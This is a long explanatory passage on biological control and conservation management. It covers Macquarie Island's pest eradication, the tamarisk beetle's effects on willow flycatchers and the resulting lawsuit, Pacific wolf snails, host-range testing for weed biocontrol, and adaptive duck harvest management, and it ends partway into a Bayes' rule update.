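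In the official 2014 evaluation, northern giant petrels were expected to recover within a few decades (Cooper 2014, *The Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project gets formally assessed*). Ten years later Kris Carlyon, a wildlife biologist with the Tasmanian government, said the scavenging birds affected by the baiting were "returning to their former numbers" (Australian Antarctic Program, *Macquarie Island's astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits*).

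The eradication removed a major food source for skuas, and the poison killed hundreds of them. The Threatened Species Recovery Hub reported in 2021 that there were 7.14 skua nests per square kilometre before the eradication, 3.73 in the first three years after it and 4.46 in the next four. Breeding success fell from about one chick per nest to less than one for every two nests, and did not recover during the study. Skuas near penguin colonies did better because they had other prey.

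Skuas had eaten rabbits for more than a century, and Springer expected the island to support fewer skuas once the rabbits were gone. Some of the decline may therefore be a return towards the number that native prey can support, but no one counted skuas before the rabbits arrived.

### The recovery so far

Burrowing petrels have gained most clearly. In the 1970s cats ate an estimated 11,000 white-headed petrels a year, and only 15% of nests produced a chick that survived to leave the nest. Bird and colleagues now estimate that there are 12,800 pairs and that about 80% of nests succeed. Blue petrels and grey petrels have recolonised the main island. Since the cats went, blue petrel numbers have grown by 14% a year and grey petrel numbers by 10%, according to the abstract of the same team's study, published by ACAP, an international agreement to protect albatrosses and petrels. Removing rats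 probably helped too, so these gains can't all be attributed to removing cats.

Plants have also recovered quickly. Carlyon, who walked the length of the island, told the Australian Antarctic Program about tussocks twice his height. Other changes are harder to explain, including a decline in gentoo penguins.

The island will stay free of these pests only if staff keep them out of ships' cargo. After the baiting, staff found mouse droppings in a delivery to the island, and in 2014 they caught a mouse in the cargo area at Hobart just before a supply voyage. A rodent-detection dog now checks cargo in Hobart and again on the island.

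In winter 2026, rangers and biologists began checking grey petrel breeding sites that nobody had monitored since 2018, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Winters return grey petrels continue to recolonise Macquarie Island*. They expect a new estimate for the whole island to take several years of surveys.

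## The tamarisk beetle and the safeguards set before its release

In 2001 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began releasing leaf beetles from Central Asia to control tamarisk, an introduced shrub or small tree that lines many rivers in the western United States. The people who released cane toads and stocked shrimp had not foreseen which animals they would harm most, but USDA knew in advance that its beetles put the southwestern willow flycatcher at risk, because this endangered songbird had come to nest in tamarisk. The department therefore agreed to conditions meant to keep the beetles away from the bird. By 2006 beetles were in the flycatcher's breeding range, and in 2009 they stripped the leaves from the trees around its nests in southern Utah.

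### Tamarisk and the flycatcher

Tamarisk, also called saltcedar, came from Eurasia in the 19th century and now covers at least 360,000 hectares, according to *Hybridization and range expansion in tamarisk beetles (Diorhabda spp.)* (Stahlke, Bitume and colleagues, 2021). Its thickets burn easily and can crowd out native plants. *Tamarix and Diorhabda leaf beetle interactions* (2013) reports that tamarisk uses much less water than early estimates assumed, and no more than the plants that might replace it, so the common complaint that it wasted scarce river water now looks weak.

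The flycatcher nests in dense growth near water. It used to nest mainly in willows and other native shrubs, but people dammed and diverted the rivers, which favoured tamarisk over willows. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher (Empidonax traillii extimus) 5-Year Status Review* (2025) cites an estimate that 62% of the bird's territories contain a substantial proportion of tamarisk.

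Supporters of the beetle expected willows to replace tamarisk, which would serve both goals. In UC Santa Barbara's *Tamarisk Biocontrol Efforts Get Evolutionary Boost*, Tom Dudley, an ecologist who helped release the beetles, accepts that they might disturb birds in the short term but argues that native vegetation is better for wildlife in the long run. However, flycatchers are short-lived and need somewhere to nest every summer, so they would be safe only if willows were already growing nearby when the tamarisk lost its leaves.

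USDA scientists began studying biological control of tamarisk in 1986 and planned a first release for June 1995. Laboratory tests indicated that the beetle would feed and breed only on tamarisk. But in February 1995 the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the flycatcher as endangered, and the Endangered Species Act then required USDA to consult the service before releasing anything that might affect the bird.

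### The conditions agreed in the 1990s

USDA proposed most of the conditions in 1997, and its partners agreed in 1999 that nobody would move the beetles without a permit. The list below comes from the account of the programme's history in *Center for Biological Diversity et al v. Vilsack et al*, a 2017 order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada.

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
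| Keep cages at least 200 miles from tamarisk where flycatchers nested | People carried beetles from a permitted site to a nesting area |
| Use no sites in Arizona or southern Nevada | Beetles spread to both |
| Cage the beetles for a year, then monitor them for two or three years before general release | Cages from 1999, open releases from 2001, general release from 2005 |
| Review the research before general release | USDA did so, but still assumed slow spread and a southern limit |
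| Replant native vegetation if necessary | USDA left most of this to land managers |
| Move no beetles without a USDA permit | Utah officials moved them |

In 1999, the Fish and Wildlife Service was still concerned that the beetles might spread quickly or survive south of 37°N, but it accepted the releases because of these conditions. USDA thought that the flycatcher's range ended at about 37°N and that the beetle could not live further south. If both assumptions had been right, the bird would have been fairly safe even if some other conditions failed. The biologists studying the beetle put its southern limit at 38°N.

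### Why the beetle was expected to fail in the south

The first beetles came from sites in China and Kazakhstan at about 44°N. Adults stop breeding and become dormant when the days get short enough in late summer. The critical day length is the day length at which half of a population becomes dormant. *Seasonal Timing of Diapause Induction Limits the Effective Range of Diorhabda elongata* (Bean, Dudley and Keller, 2007) reports a critical day length between 14 hours 50 minutes and 15 hours 8 minutes, depending on temperature.

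Summer days are shorter further south, so beetles there became dormant while the tamarisk was still in full leaf. They used up their reserves and died before spring. This explanation fits the field results, since the beetles failed to establish south of the 38th parallel in California and Texas.

This was good evidence about the beetles that USDA had released, but their response to day length was inherited. In the south, a beetle that stayed active slightly later could lay more eggs and had a shorter wait until spring, so later dormancy would tend to become more common with each generation.

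Bean, Dalin and Dudley (2012), in *Evolution of critical day length for diapause induction enables range expansion*, tested beetles from four North American sites seven years after the first releases. The critical day length, below which beetles enter dormancy, had fallen, and it varied steadily from north to south. At one site, the change was associated with 16 more days of breeding a year. According to UC Santa Barbara, beetles along the Arkansas River in Colorado went dormant in late July in 2003 but stayed active until mid-August in 2008.

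Bean, Dudley and Dalin later reported in *Tamarisk biocontrol* (2014) a critical day length of 14.6 hours at Delta, Utah, their northernmost site. At 36.5°N, in hot conditions, it was 14.28 hours, about 19 minutes shorter than at Delta. Even these southern beetles became dormant three months before the tamarisk shed its leaves, which helps explain why their advance slowed near the 36th parallel. Evolution had therefore moved the beetles' southern limit by about two degrees of latitude but had not removed it.

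The beetles' reproduction has also changed. Clark, Bitume and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of reproductive life-history and dispersal traits during the range expansion*, found that beetles from the southern edge laid more eggs and began breeding younger than beetles from the original release sites. Their diet seems more stable, as Clark (2024) reports in *Evolution at the Edge* that the beetles' use of host plants had not changed even after years of interbreeding between the released species.

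### Beetles carried to St George

The beetles first reached the flycatchers because people moved them, not through evolution. State and local officials in Utah collected beetles from the research site at Delta and released them near St George, on the Virgin River, to control tamarisk. The district court found no sign that any other site had contributed to the beetles' spread south.

St George lies at about 37°N, almost exactly on the line that was supposed to separate beetles from flycatchers, and less than 200 miles from Delta in a straight line. Whoever approved the Delta site may not have known that flycatchers nested in tamarisk at St George.

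USDA's part in this is disputed. Before the release, one of its employees gave a talk on the benefits of the beetles. The conservation groups that later sued said the employee had encouraged local people to get around the federal rules, while the government said the employee had only explained the rules. The court did not decide who was right.

The court order also says that USDA left Utah out of its 2005 programme because of an earlier release at St George. If so, the department knew that someone had broken the rules before it approved releases in 13 other states. But the Fish and Wildlife Service says the beetles first appeared at St George in 2006, and the court says USDA learned only in September 2008 that the beetles had reached protected flycatcher habitat.

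The beetles may not have needed to evolve to survive at St George. Bean and colleagues calculated in 2007 that the original strain could breed for part of the summer anywhere north of 36°20′N, although they expected many to die. Evolution probably mattered more as the beetles moved down the Virgin and Colorado rivers, where the original strain would have had little or no breeding season.

### Southern strains released in Texas

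Because the first beetles failed in the south, scientists looked for others better suited to it. Between 2003 and 2009, the USDA released three more species in Texas, from Uzbekistan, Crete and Tunisia. In *Seasonal Adaptations to Day Length in Ecotypes of Diorhabda spp* (2010), Dalin, Bean and colleagues found that southern strains could produce up to four generations a year at sites south of 38°N, while northern strains produced one or two. The Tunisian species later spread into flycatcher habitat along the Rio Grande in New Mexico and the Gila River in Arizona.

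USDA was therefore relying on the 37°N limit in its 2005 assessment while releasing beetles in Texas that could live well south of it. The court accepted that scientists at the time had not distinguished between strains, but this only partly excuses the agency. Although biologists did not yet classify all the beetles as separate species, they had collected the new ones from other regions because the first ones did badly in the south.

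In early 2009, USDA staff learned at a conference in Reno that beetles were breeding as far south as 32°N. These were probably southern strains, since the northern species had slowed near 36°N.

### Who was responsible for replanting

In the 1997 proposal, USDA said that any necessary replanting would take place several years before the beetles arrived. It made one of its own agencies, the Natural Resources Conservation Service (NRCS), responsible for encouraging natural regrowth, and left planting by hand to whichever agency managed each site.

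The Fish and Wildlife Service saw the weakness in this arrangement before the general release. It asked USDA to meet with land managers in each state to agree on control methods and funding, and to prepare a contingency plan in case the beetles spread faster than expected. In reply, USDA promised in 2004 to draw up restoration plans if monitoring showed they were needed.

By 2005 the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the USDA agency running the general release, had promised to replant where necessary at its own sites. Elsewhere, landowners and managers were solely responsible for unexpected effects. All the APHIS sites were north of 37°N, so the promise did not cover the places where flycatchers would lose their nesting trees. The landowners and managers responsible there had often played no part in releasing the beetles.

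### Ending the programme in 2010

In 2010 APHIS ended the programme, cancelled the release permits and discouraged people from moving beetles. It considered eradicating them but decided this would cost too much, would probably fail and might harm other species. It also said it could not act alone.

Cancelling permits stopped new authorised releases, but the beetles already in the wild kept breeding and could spread about 25 miles a year. The Fish and Wildlife Service agreed with APHIS that ending the programme was unlikely to harm the flycatcher. This was reasonable as a narrow comparison, since stopping the releases could hardly be worse than continuing them. But the assessment did not use the condition of the rivers before the beetles arrived as its baseline, so it did not require anyone to repair the damage.

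### The 2017 ruling and the 2018 order

The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, sued in 2013 with the Maricopa Audubon Society and one of its own members, Robin Silver. In July 2017, Judge Richard Boulware explained in a written order why the government had won on four of the five claims:

- Ending the programme had not put the flycatcher in jeopardy, and the beetles in its habitat had come from unauthorised state and local action.
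- USDA had been entitled to consult only about ending the 2005 programme, without reopening everything it had done since the 1990s.
- APHIS had not broken its promises to repair damage, because those promises covered only its own sites.
- The department did not have to update its environmental assessments, because no major federal action was still under way.

The groups won on the remaining claim. The Endangered Species Act also requires federal agencies to take positive steps to conserve endangered species, and the judge held that stopping a harmful programme did not count as one. USDA knew the flycatcher's habitat was deteriorating but had not identified any conservation programme of its own since 2010.

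The *Remedial Order* issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada in June 2018 gave USDA 15 months to develop a programme and required a progress report every six months. The department had to consider, but did not have to adopt, a multi-state eradication plan, funding for willow and cottonwood planting at threatened nest sites, and measures to ban or discourage the movement of beetles within states.

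APHIS's response, set out in its *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher Conservation Program* (2019), was to pay first for maps, habitat models, and surveys of flycatchers and beetles, and to consider habitat work in later years. It rejected a quarantine because its powers covered only movement between states, and it expected little cooperation from the states on movement within them. People were still moving beetles within some states in 2019, although APHIS had urged landowners in January 2018 not to. The agency also said that it managed no land and could not make anyone change how they used water.

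Other organizations did more of the planting. NRCS's *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher Initiative* (2026) reports that the agency spent $9.9 million between 2012 and 2024 on work with 131 ranchers, including about 2,300 hectares of native planting. The work began before the lawsuit, and the final report measures land and spending but not changes in flycatcher numbers. *Restoring Native Habitat Refugia for the Southwestern Willow Flycatcher*, from the conservation foundation NFWF, describes a grant of about $102,000 to a local partnership to restore some 80 hectares along the Gila River.

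### What happened to the flycatchers

Paxton and colleagues (2011), in *Tamarisk biocontrol using tamarisk beetles*, predicted that the effects on birds would vary between species and populations. Later monitoring supports this. For flycatchers, much has depended on when the trees lost their leaves and whether willows grew nearby.

*Southwestern Willow Flycatcher Monitoring, May-August 2025* (Edwards and Woodhouse, 2025) reports that the share of nests at St George that fledged at least one chick fell from 70% in 2008 to 13% in 2009. The beetles had stripped the leaves from the trees at the peak of the breeding season, which exposed the nests to predators and harsh weather. In 2010 most of the birds moved to nearby willows, and breeding improved.

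From 2013, many flycatchers went back to nesting in tamarisk, which hides nests well while it has leaves. This was usually safe because the beetles didn't strip the trees until most chicks had left. But in 2018 and 2019 the beetles stripped them in early July, which again reduced the birds' breeding success. In 2025 the trees stayed green until mid-August, and two-thirds of the nests succeeded, compared with an average of 48% over the years of monitoring.

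St George had 13 territories in 2025, up from seven in 2022 and 2023 but below the 16 in 2008. Numbers this small are hard to interpret. Cowbirds, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests, also reduce breeding success, and a fire in 2023 burned about 80% of the nesting habitat at the main marsh. The beetles clearly caused a very bad year in 2009, but these figures don't show a lasting collapse.

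The outcome was worse downstream at Mormon Mesa, in Nevada, where the flycatchers had no willows to move to. Two years of defoliation killed back 84% of the tamarisk, and the birds' breeding success and population both fell. On the lower Colorado River, the flycatcher population had peaked at about 30 territories in 2004 and was already declining when beetles arrived in 2017. By 2024, surveyors found no territories below Hoover Dam. Fire and river management also damaged the habitat there, so the beetles are only one likely cause.

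Elsewhere the harm has been smaller. At Elephant Butte Reservoir in New Mexico, falling water levels happened to let native vegetation grow just as the beetles arrived, and flycatcher territories held steady or increased. Along the San Pedro, Hassayampa and upper Verde rivers in Arizona, where the birds nest mostly in native trees, biologists have detected no effect on nesting habitat.

There is also no sign yet of a range-wide collapse. An estimate based on surveys up to 2012 put the total at 1,629 territories. Annual counts between 2011 and 2023 ranged from 940 to 1,458, but surveyors did not visit every site each year. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service thinks complete surveys over the past decade might have found about as many territories as the earlier estimate, or a few hundred more in some years.

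This is less reassuring than it seems, because the beetles only recently reached two of the largest populations, at Roosevelt Lake and along the Gila River in Arizona. Both nest largely in tamarisk, and the service expects them to decline. In May 2025 the Bryce Fire burned about 1,300 hectares of mostly tamarisk along the Gila. Surveyors had counted 331 territories on one group of preserves in the area the year before. Beetles had periodically stripped the trees that burned, and dead leaves and twigs make fires burn hotter and spread faster. But tamarisk burns readily even when green, and nobody has measured how much the beetles contributed to this fire.

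### Why native trees did not take over

USDA had predicted a "consequent and concurrent increase in the native plant community" as tamarisk declined. The service's 2025 review reports that native trees have not yet flourished since the beetles arrived. No new flycatcher habitat has developed where the birds used to nest in tamarisk along the lower Colorado, Virgin and Rio Grande.

The review cites a 2017 comparison of 416 sites where people had used beetles, machinery, fire or other methods against tamarisk. Native plant cover increased only slightly where people had actively removed the tamarisk, and replanting did not consistently help. Native plants did better with permanent stream flow, more rain, less grazing and less salty soil. Tamarisk was often a symptom of how dams and pumping had changed a river, so killing it did not restore the conditions willows need.

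Between 2011 and 2013, state biologists and their partners carried out a more complete restoration at one site at St George, removing some of the tamarisk, planting willows and redirecting water into the site. Edwards and Woodhouse report that flycatchers, which had not used the site before, have bred there every year since 2021. Five females nested there in 2025. But the birds took about eight years to move in after the work ended, much longer than the beetles took to reach St George.

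## Predatory snails in the Pacific, and testing what a species eats before release

The rosy wolf snail (*Euglandina rosea*), a predator from the south-eastern United States, eats many kinds of prey, unlike the tamarisk beetle, which had passed tests of its diet. From the 1950s, agricultural officials spread the snail around the Pacific to control a crop pest, although snail specialists objected. It did not control the pest, and it helped to wipe out native snails on many islands. People who release insects against weeds now test the insects' diets first and have a much better record, although there has been little follow-up.

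### The wolf snail and the giant African snail

The giant African snail became established in Hawaii in 1936, and by the mid-1940s farmers saw it as a serious pest. In 1947 a US scientific board, Hawaii's agriculture board and the sugar planters' association began looking for animals that would eat it. Christensen, Cowie and colleagues (2021), in *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs*, report that Hawaii released 17 species of predatory snail and that at least three became established. Agricultural authorities then took one of them, the wolf snail, to many other islands. Biologists have since found that the snails called wolf snails belonged to at least two species.

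There is no good evidence that wolf snails ever controlled giant African snails. The pest often multiplies quickly after reaching an island and becomes scarcer some years later, even where there are no wolf snails. Officials who release a predator near the peak will probably see a decline even if the predator has no effect, and can easily credit the predator. To test whether wolf snails caused the decline, they would have had to count the pest before and after the release, in places with and without wolf snails. Christensen and colleagues know of no snail-control programme in the Pacific that has demonstrated success.

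Snail specialists predicted from the start that the predators would destroy native snails and fail to control the African snail. Releases continued into the 1990s, even after biologists had documented extinctions. Christensen and colleagues, who are snail specialists themselves, blame agricultural authorities that relied on entomologists. These entomologists were used to insects with narrow diets and often went ahead over the objections of people who knew snails. Without proper counts, the authorities also had no figures showing that the method had failed, which probably helped the releases continue.

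Messing and Wright say that most releases of snails and vertebrates took place before governments oversaw biological control. This is true of Hawaii's mongooses but not of its wolf snails, which trained entomologists released under the government's authority after Hawaii set up its regulatory system in 1944.

Wolf snails were probably the main cause of many extinctions in Hawaii and French Polynesia, and they also harmed native snails in Bermuda, Mauritius and Rodrigues. In Hawaii they harmed, among others, *Achatinella*, a genus of colourful tree snails that rats, shell collectors and forest clearance had already reduced. The US Fish and Wildlife Service lists nine species and one whole genus of land snails from US Pacific islands as endangered or threatened, and considers released predators a danger to all of them.

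People have also moved a predatory flatworm, *Platydemus manokwari*, between islands to control the same pest, though many introductions were probably accidental. On Chichijima, in Japan's Ogasawara Islands, it wiped out most of the native *Mandarina* snails and nearly eliminated the wolf snails too.

### Partula snails in zoos

Officials released the wolf snail on Moorea, in French Polynesia, in 1977. Ten years later, biologists could find none of the island's *Partula* tree snails in the wild. Researchers had studied these snails for decades because their forms differed between neighbouring valleys, and had taken some into captivity before the population collapsed. Zoos in Britain, the United States and elsewhere then bred several species from Moorea and nearby islands.

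Since 2015 the zoos have been returning snails to French Polynesia. In 2024 field workers on Moorea found wild-born adult *Partula tohiveana*, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature has since moved the species from "extinct in the wild" to "critically endangered". This is an early success for one species, and wolf snails still live on the islands.

A captive population can also die out. *Partula turgida*, from the island of Raiatea, survived only at London Zoo, where a parasite infected the colony and the last snail died in 1996. Zoos can save only the species that someone collects in time, and for *Partula* this depended on scientists who happened to be studying the snails already.

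### How host-range testing works

Nobody tested whether cane toads ate Queensland's cane beetles before releasing the toads, but feeding tests are now routine for insects released to control weeds. Researchers first choose which plants to test, including many close relatives of the weed and fewer distant ones, because related plants tend to share the chemistry and other traits that a specialised insect uses to recognise its food. They also include crops, ornamental plants and rare native species. If a plant is too rare to use, they test a common relative instead.

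In a no-choice trial, researchers confine the insect with one plant species at a time to find its fundamental host range, meaning every plant on which it can complete its life cycle. In a choice trial, they offer the weed and other plants together, ideally outdoors, which better indicates the realised host range, the plants it uses in nature. Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues (2014), in *Successes We May Not Have Had*, note that the realised range is always narrower in published comparisons. In the wild, an insect or mite has to find a plant, recognise it and arrive in the right season, and a cage removes most of these obstacles. For example, the gorse spider mite laid eggs on dwarf beans in tests but never colonises beans in the field, according to Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book*.

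Researchers also check what the insect eats in its home range, especially where related plants grow beside the weed. These checks can't include plants that grow only in the country planning the release, so they can only supplement the cage trials.

In the United States, researchers then submit a petition to the Technical Advisory Group, a committee of federal agencies and other bodies that includes Canadian and Mexican representatives. The group makes a recommendation to APHIS, which does not have to follow it. If the group supports the release, APHIS consults tribal nations and the Fish and Wildlife Service, and prepares an environmental assessment. A permit can cover all 48 contiguous states. This makes sense because a successful insect will spread, and APHIS treats a release at one site as a release everywhere the insect could live.

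### A weevil for yellow starthistle

Yellow starthistle is a spiny Mediterranean plant that covers about 8 million hectares of western North America and poisons horses that eat it. USDA APHIS's *Field Release of Ceratapion basicorne* (2019) assesses a small weevil whose larvae tunnel into the plant's root crown and stunt its growth. The assessment includes a study by the USDA entomologist Lincoln Smith, who tested the weevil on 51 other species in the daisy family, 25 of them native to North America.

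Smith kept each female on a cut starthistle leaf until she laid an egg, enclosed her in a clear tube on a leaf of the test plant for four or five days, and then returned her to starthistle. If the female died or laid no more eggs, Smith discarded the trial and repeated it. This ensured that a lack of eggs on the test plant was not due to an infertile or dying female. Smith later dissected the test plants to see whether any larvae had developed.

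| Plant | Why it matters | Trials with eggs | Trials with pupae or adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow starthistle | Target weed | 99% | 88% |
| Bachelor's button | Ornamental, also a weed | 100% | 100% |
| Safflower | Crop | 61% | 38% |
| American basketflower | Native | 39% | 0% |
| La Graciosa thistle | Endangered native | 56% | 0% |
| Artichoke | Crop | 0% | 0% |
| Sunflower | Native and crop | 0% | 0% |

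Weevils reached the pupal or adult stage on eight species besides starthistle, all of them close relatives and none native. None developed on La Graciosa thistle, but nine trials would be weak evidence by themselves. If a quarter of such plants could support a weevil, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none in nine trials. But Smith tested nine species in the same genus, *Cirsium*, and no larvae developed in 94 trials.

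Safflower was the difficult case because the weevil could clearly live on it in a cage. In eastern Turkey, where safflower and starthistle both grow, researchers looked for the weevil in safflower for three years and never found it. At two of their sites, insects had infested 48% to 98% of the starthistle and none of the safflower. In a later field experiment, weevils infested 54% of the starthistle plants and none of the 1,021 safflower plants.

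The advisory group recommended release in September 2006, and the Fish and Wildlife Service agreed in May 2008 that the weevil was unlikely to harm listed thistles. APHIS invited public comments in March 2009 (Federal Register, 2019), then refused permission because the weevil might harm safflower. Hinz and colleagues (2014) criticised this decision because the agency seemed to have ignored the field results. APHIS accepted those results in its final assessment of August 2019, almost 13 years after the group's recommendation.

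### The safety record of weed control

Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, reviewed 512 species released against weeds. They graded recorded harm to other plants as minimal, minor, moderate, major or massive, and called it significant only if it was moderate or worse, meaning it affected a plant population and not just individual plants. More than 99% of the released species had no known significant effect.

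The paper also uses the figure 91.6% for two different claims. In the abstract, it is the share of recorded direct impacts that were minimal or minor. In the results, it is the share of released species with no recorded impact. The paper's counts match the second claim (469 of 512, or 91.6%) but give a slightly different figure for the first (129 of 140, or 92.1%). The difference is trivial, but readers could easily confuse the two claims.

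Four insects caused all the significant direct harm, all of it to cacti and thistles in the same genus as a target weed. The most famous is the cactus moth that had cleared Queensland's prickly pear. In 1957 people released it in the Caribbean to control native cacti they regarded as weeds. It later reached Florida, either on its own or on nursery plants, and now threatens a very rare native cactus there.

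The other three are weevils that attack thistles. One of them, *Rhinocyllus conicus*, has attacked more than a fifth of North America's native *Cirsium* species, according to Messing and Wright, and native flies that feed in those thistles have also declined. Before its release in the United States in 1969, researchers had found it on several kinds of thistle in Europe. They tested it on only one native American thistle, and only to see whether adults would eat it. American regulators did not yet require tests on native plants. Better testing would not have prevented the damage unless regulators also cared about native thistles.

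A newer review, *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019), covers 457 species deliberately released up to 2008. It found that 60 of them (13.1%) had attacked non-target plants in the field. The share that did so fell over time, as did the share that caused sustained attacks, in which the insect can maintain a population on the non-target plant without the weed.

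| | First released before about 1960 | First released 1991–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Released species that attacked non-target plants | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| Released species that caused sustained attacks | 12% | 1% |

Stricter rules and better tests probably explain much of this improvement. But the fall in the first row is only borderline statistically significant, and biologists have had less time to notice attacks by the species released more recently.

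### How much harm has gone unnoticed

Both reviews depend on someone having looked for damage and recorded it. Suckling and Sforza acknowledge that most programmes lacked follow-up studies, but think that serious declines would usually have been noticed. The 2019 review partly supports both points. It also drew on theses, unpublished reports and personal communications, and found attacks by 13.1% of released species, compared with 8.4% in the earlier review, but did not find many more species that were seriously harming plant populations.

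New Zealand probably has the most thorough surveys. Eight of the 50 species released there against weeds (16%) have attacked other plants. But biologists have systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50, and 24% of those have attacked other plants. Other countries may be underestimating minor attacks by at least as much.

Harm to animals is even easier to miss. In 2014 Suckling and Sforza described the tamarisk beetle's effect on flycatchers as hypothetical and said they had found no reports of nest failure. But the flycatchers' nesting success at St George had collapsed in 2009 after the beetles stripped the leaves from the trees.

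Sun, Müller-Schärer and Schaffner (2022), in *Fighting neobiota with neobiota*, argue for using biological control against weeds more often, but they too describe monitoring after release as sporadic. They also say that tests before release have predicted attacks on other plants with more than 99% accuracy. But this figure counts unmonitored releases as correct predictions if nobody has reported an attack, and it excludes most of the unpredicted attacks. Of the 62 that the 2019 review lists, 58 were on plants that researchers had never tested.

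In the remaining four cases, researchers had tested the plant and wrongly considered it safe. Two of the insects, including a seed beetle released in New Zealand against broom, had gone through choice trials only. In the field, the seed beetle was sometimes active when the broom had no suitable pods, so it had to use another plant. In the third case, the insects released came from a different population from the one tested. In the fourth, a leaf beetle fed on sunflowers when pollen from its usual host had landed on them. None of these errors did serious lasting harm, but they show why researchers need no-choice trials as well as choice trials and should release only descendants of the insects they tested.

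The safety record of weed control is also weak evidence about the safety of releasing predators and parasites of animals. Messing and Wright note that parasitic wasps often find their hosts through cues in the habitat, so a species' relatedness to the target pest is a poorer guide to whether it will be attacked than it is in weed control. Identifying the released species can be difficult too. In 2000 Australian researchers released a French fly against pest snails, and later found that it was not the species they had thought. Under a voluntary code for weed control, which iBiocontrol's *Classical Weed Biocontrol* dates to 1999, practitioners should make sure they release only the intended species. Christensen and colleagues say there is no equivalent code for controlling animal pests.

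Records from the home range can also mislead if people have looked in too few places. In 1942 an entomologist working for Hawaii's sugar planters released two parasitic wasps from Texas to control a caterpillar that eats sugar cane. Both now attack a native Hawaiian moth. Kaufman and Wright (2017), in *Assessing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Approaches for Insect Biological Control Introductions*, examined whether older records could have predicted this. They found records only from farmland and grassland, so a forecast based only on those records put the wasps' chance of reaching the moth's forest and shrubland habitat at zero. They conclude that records from the home range allow reasonable predictions only if they are thorough.

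### Gall flies, deer mice and hantavirus

The specialised flies that scientists released to control spotted knapweed spend the winter as larvae inside the plant's seed heads, where deer mice eat them. Deer mice can carry hantavirus, a potentially fatal virus that people can catch from the mice's droppings, according to Grist. In 2006 the ecologists Dean Pearson and Ragan Callaway reported that mice testing positive for the virus were more than three times as abundant where the flies provided food. They did not measure illness in people, so the extra risk to humans is unknown.

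Feeding trials could not have revealed this, because they don't test what will eat the insect. Suckling and Sforza listed the increase in mice as a possible moderate effect that still needed better evidence. They argued that the increase would last only until the knapweed declined or something else changed. This is not very reassuring, since the flies did little to the knapweed for decades and so kept their food supply.

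The 2019 review cites earlier proposals that insects which become abundant without reducing the weed are the most likely to cause indirect harm. If so, researchers testing an insect's safety should also test whether it reduces the weed. Sun and colleagues say researchers have not regularly searched for indirect effects, and recommend studying food webs before a release. Even the starthistle assessment, which examined plants in great detail, did not cover which animals might eat the weevils.

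### The cost of caution

Refusing a release also does harm, because the weed or pest keeps spreading and people often use more pesticide. Hinz and colleagues' 2014 paper describes five successful species that American regulators would probably reject today. One is a leaf beetle introduced in 1945 to control St John's wort, a weed of pastures and rangeland. In California it reduced the infested area from more than 800,000 hectares to less than 1% of that, and saved farmers over $20 million between 1953 and 1959.

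In tests, the beetle could breed on native relatives of the weed and on an ornamental shrub. It attacked some of them in the field, but reports of damage to the shrub became less common as the weed and the beetles declined. The native species it most clearly attacked is still common where it grows alongside the weed. Hinz and colleagues chose these five cases because they had turned out well, so we can't infer from them how many rejected insects would have been equally harmless.

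Regulators can also delay an insect that passes every test. Messing and Wright describe their own attempt to introduce a parasitic wasp to Hawaii to control the Mediterranean fruit fly, a major crop pest. In tests, the wasp did not attack any of five other flies: three pests, one used to control weeds, and one native to the rainforest. After more than two years of research, the state still had not given them a permit.

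In New Zealand, researchers gave up on a very promising insect for controlling broom because tests suggested it might damage kōwhai, a native tree. Landcare Research says some damage to other plants may be acceptable if leaving the weed alone would do more harm. That comparison can be hard to make, as it is for the starthistle weevil. Estimates of the benefit of controlling starthistle in California alone range from $40 million to $1.4 billion, but the weevil only stunts the plant, by up to 23% in a greenhouse trial. Nobody knows how much of the benefit was lost to 13 years of delay.

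Waiting at least left the option of releasing the weevil later, but nobody has been able to remove the wolf snail from the islands where it spread. Hinz and colleagues' 2014 paper recommends that APHIS give more weight to what insects eat in the field, compare the risks of a release with its benefits, and require monitoring of both the weed and other plants as a condition of the permit.

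## Harvest rules that change with monitoring: ducks and fisheries

Managers can't undo the release of a snail, so most of the protection has to come beforehand. Mistakes in hunting and fishing limits are easier to correct because a government can set new limits every year. In adaptive management, managers use these chances to revise. They write down competing predictions about an action, take the action, monitor the result, and adjust by a rule they set in advance. The United States has regulated duck hunting this way since 1995, and a commission of fishing nations uses a related method for southern bluefin tuna. Canada also monitored its northern cod and revised the catch limits, but the stock still collapsed.

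### How the United States sets duck seasons

Biologists have long disagreed about whether hunting makes ducks scarcer. Hunting deaths may be additive, which means they add to deaths from other causes. They may instead be compensatory, which means fewer of the remaining ducks die of other causes, so moderate hunting has little effect on how many are alive by spring. Biologists have also disagreed about density dependence, or how sharply breeding success falls as ducks become more crowded.

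The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service built four models of the mallards that breed in the middle of the continent, pairing either additive or compensatory hunting deaths with either weak or strong density dependence. Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky (2002) report in *Conditions and Limitations on Learning in the Adaptive Management of Mallard Harvests* that each model began with a weight of 25% in 1995. The model with additive deaths and weak density dependence leads to the most cautious hunting, and the model with compensatory deaths and strong density dependence allows the most hunting.

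Every spring, crews survey breeding ducks across more than two million square miles of North America, mostly from aircraft (Dooley, Rhodes and Zimpfer, *Waterfowl Population Status, 2026*, 2026). On the prairies, ground crews cover part of the route to estimate how many birds the aerial crews missed. Crews there also count ponds, because mallards' breeding success depends on water.

The service then picks one of four options for each flyway, a region that roughly follows a migration route. *Duck season regulatory alternatives*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the options as closed, restrictive, moderate and liberal. In the Atlantic Flyway, a restrictive season lasts 30 days with a limit of three ducks a day, and a liberal one lasts 60 days with a limit of six.

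The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes how a computer calculates in advance which option should give the largest total long-run harvest for each combination of duck and pond numbers. Each model then predicts the next spring's count, and those that predict well get more weight in the next calculation.

### One update with Bayes' rule

The weights change by Bayes' rule:

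new weight of a model = (old weight × probability of the count under that model) ÷ (the sum of the same product for all models)

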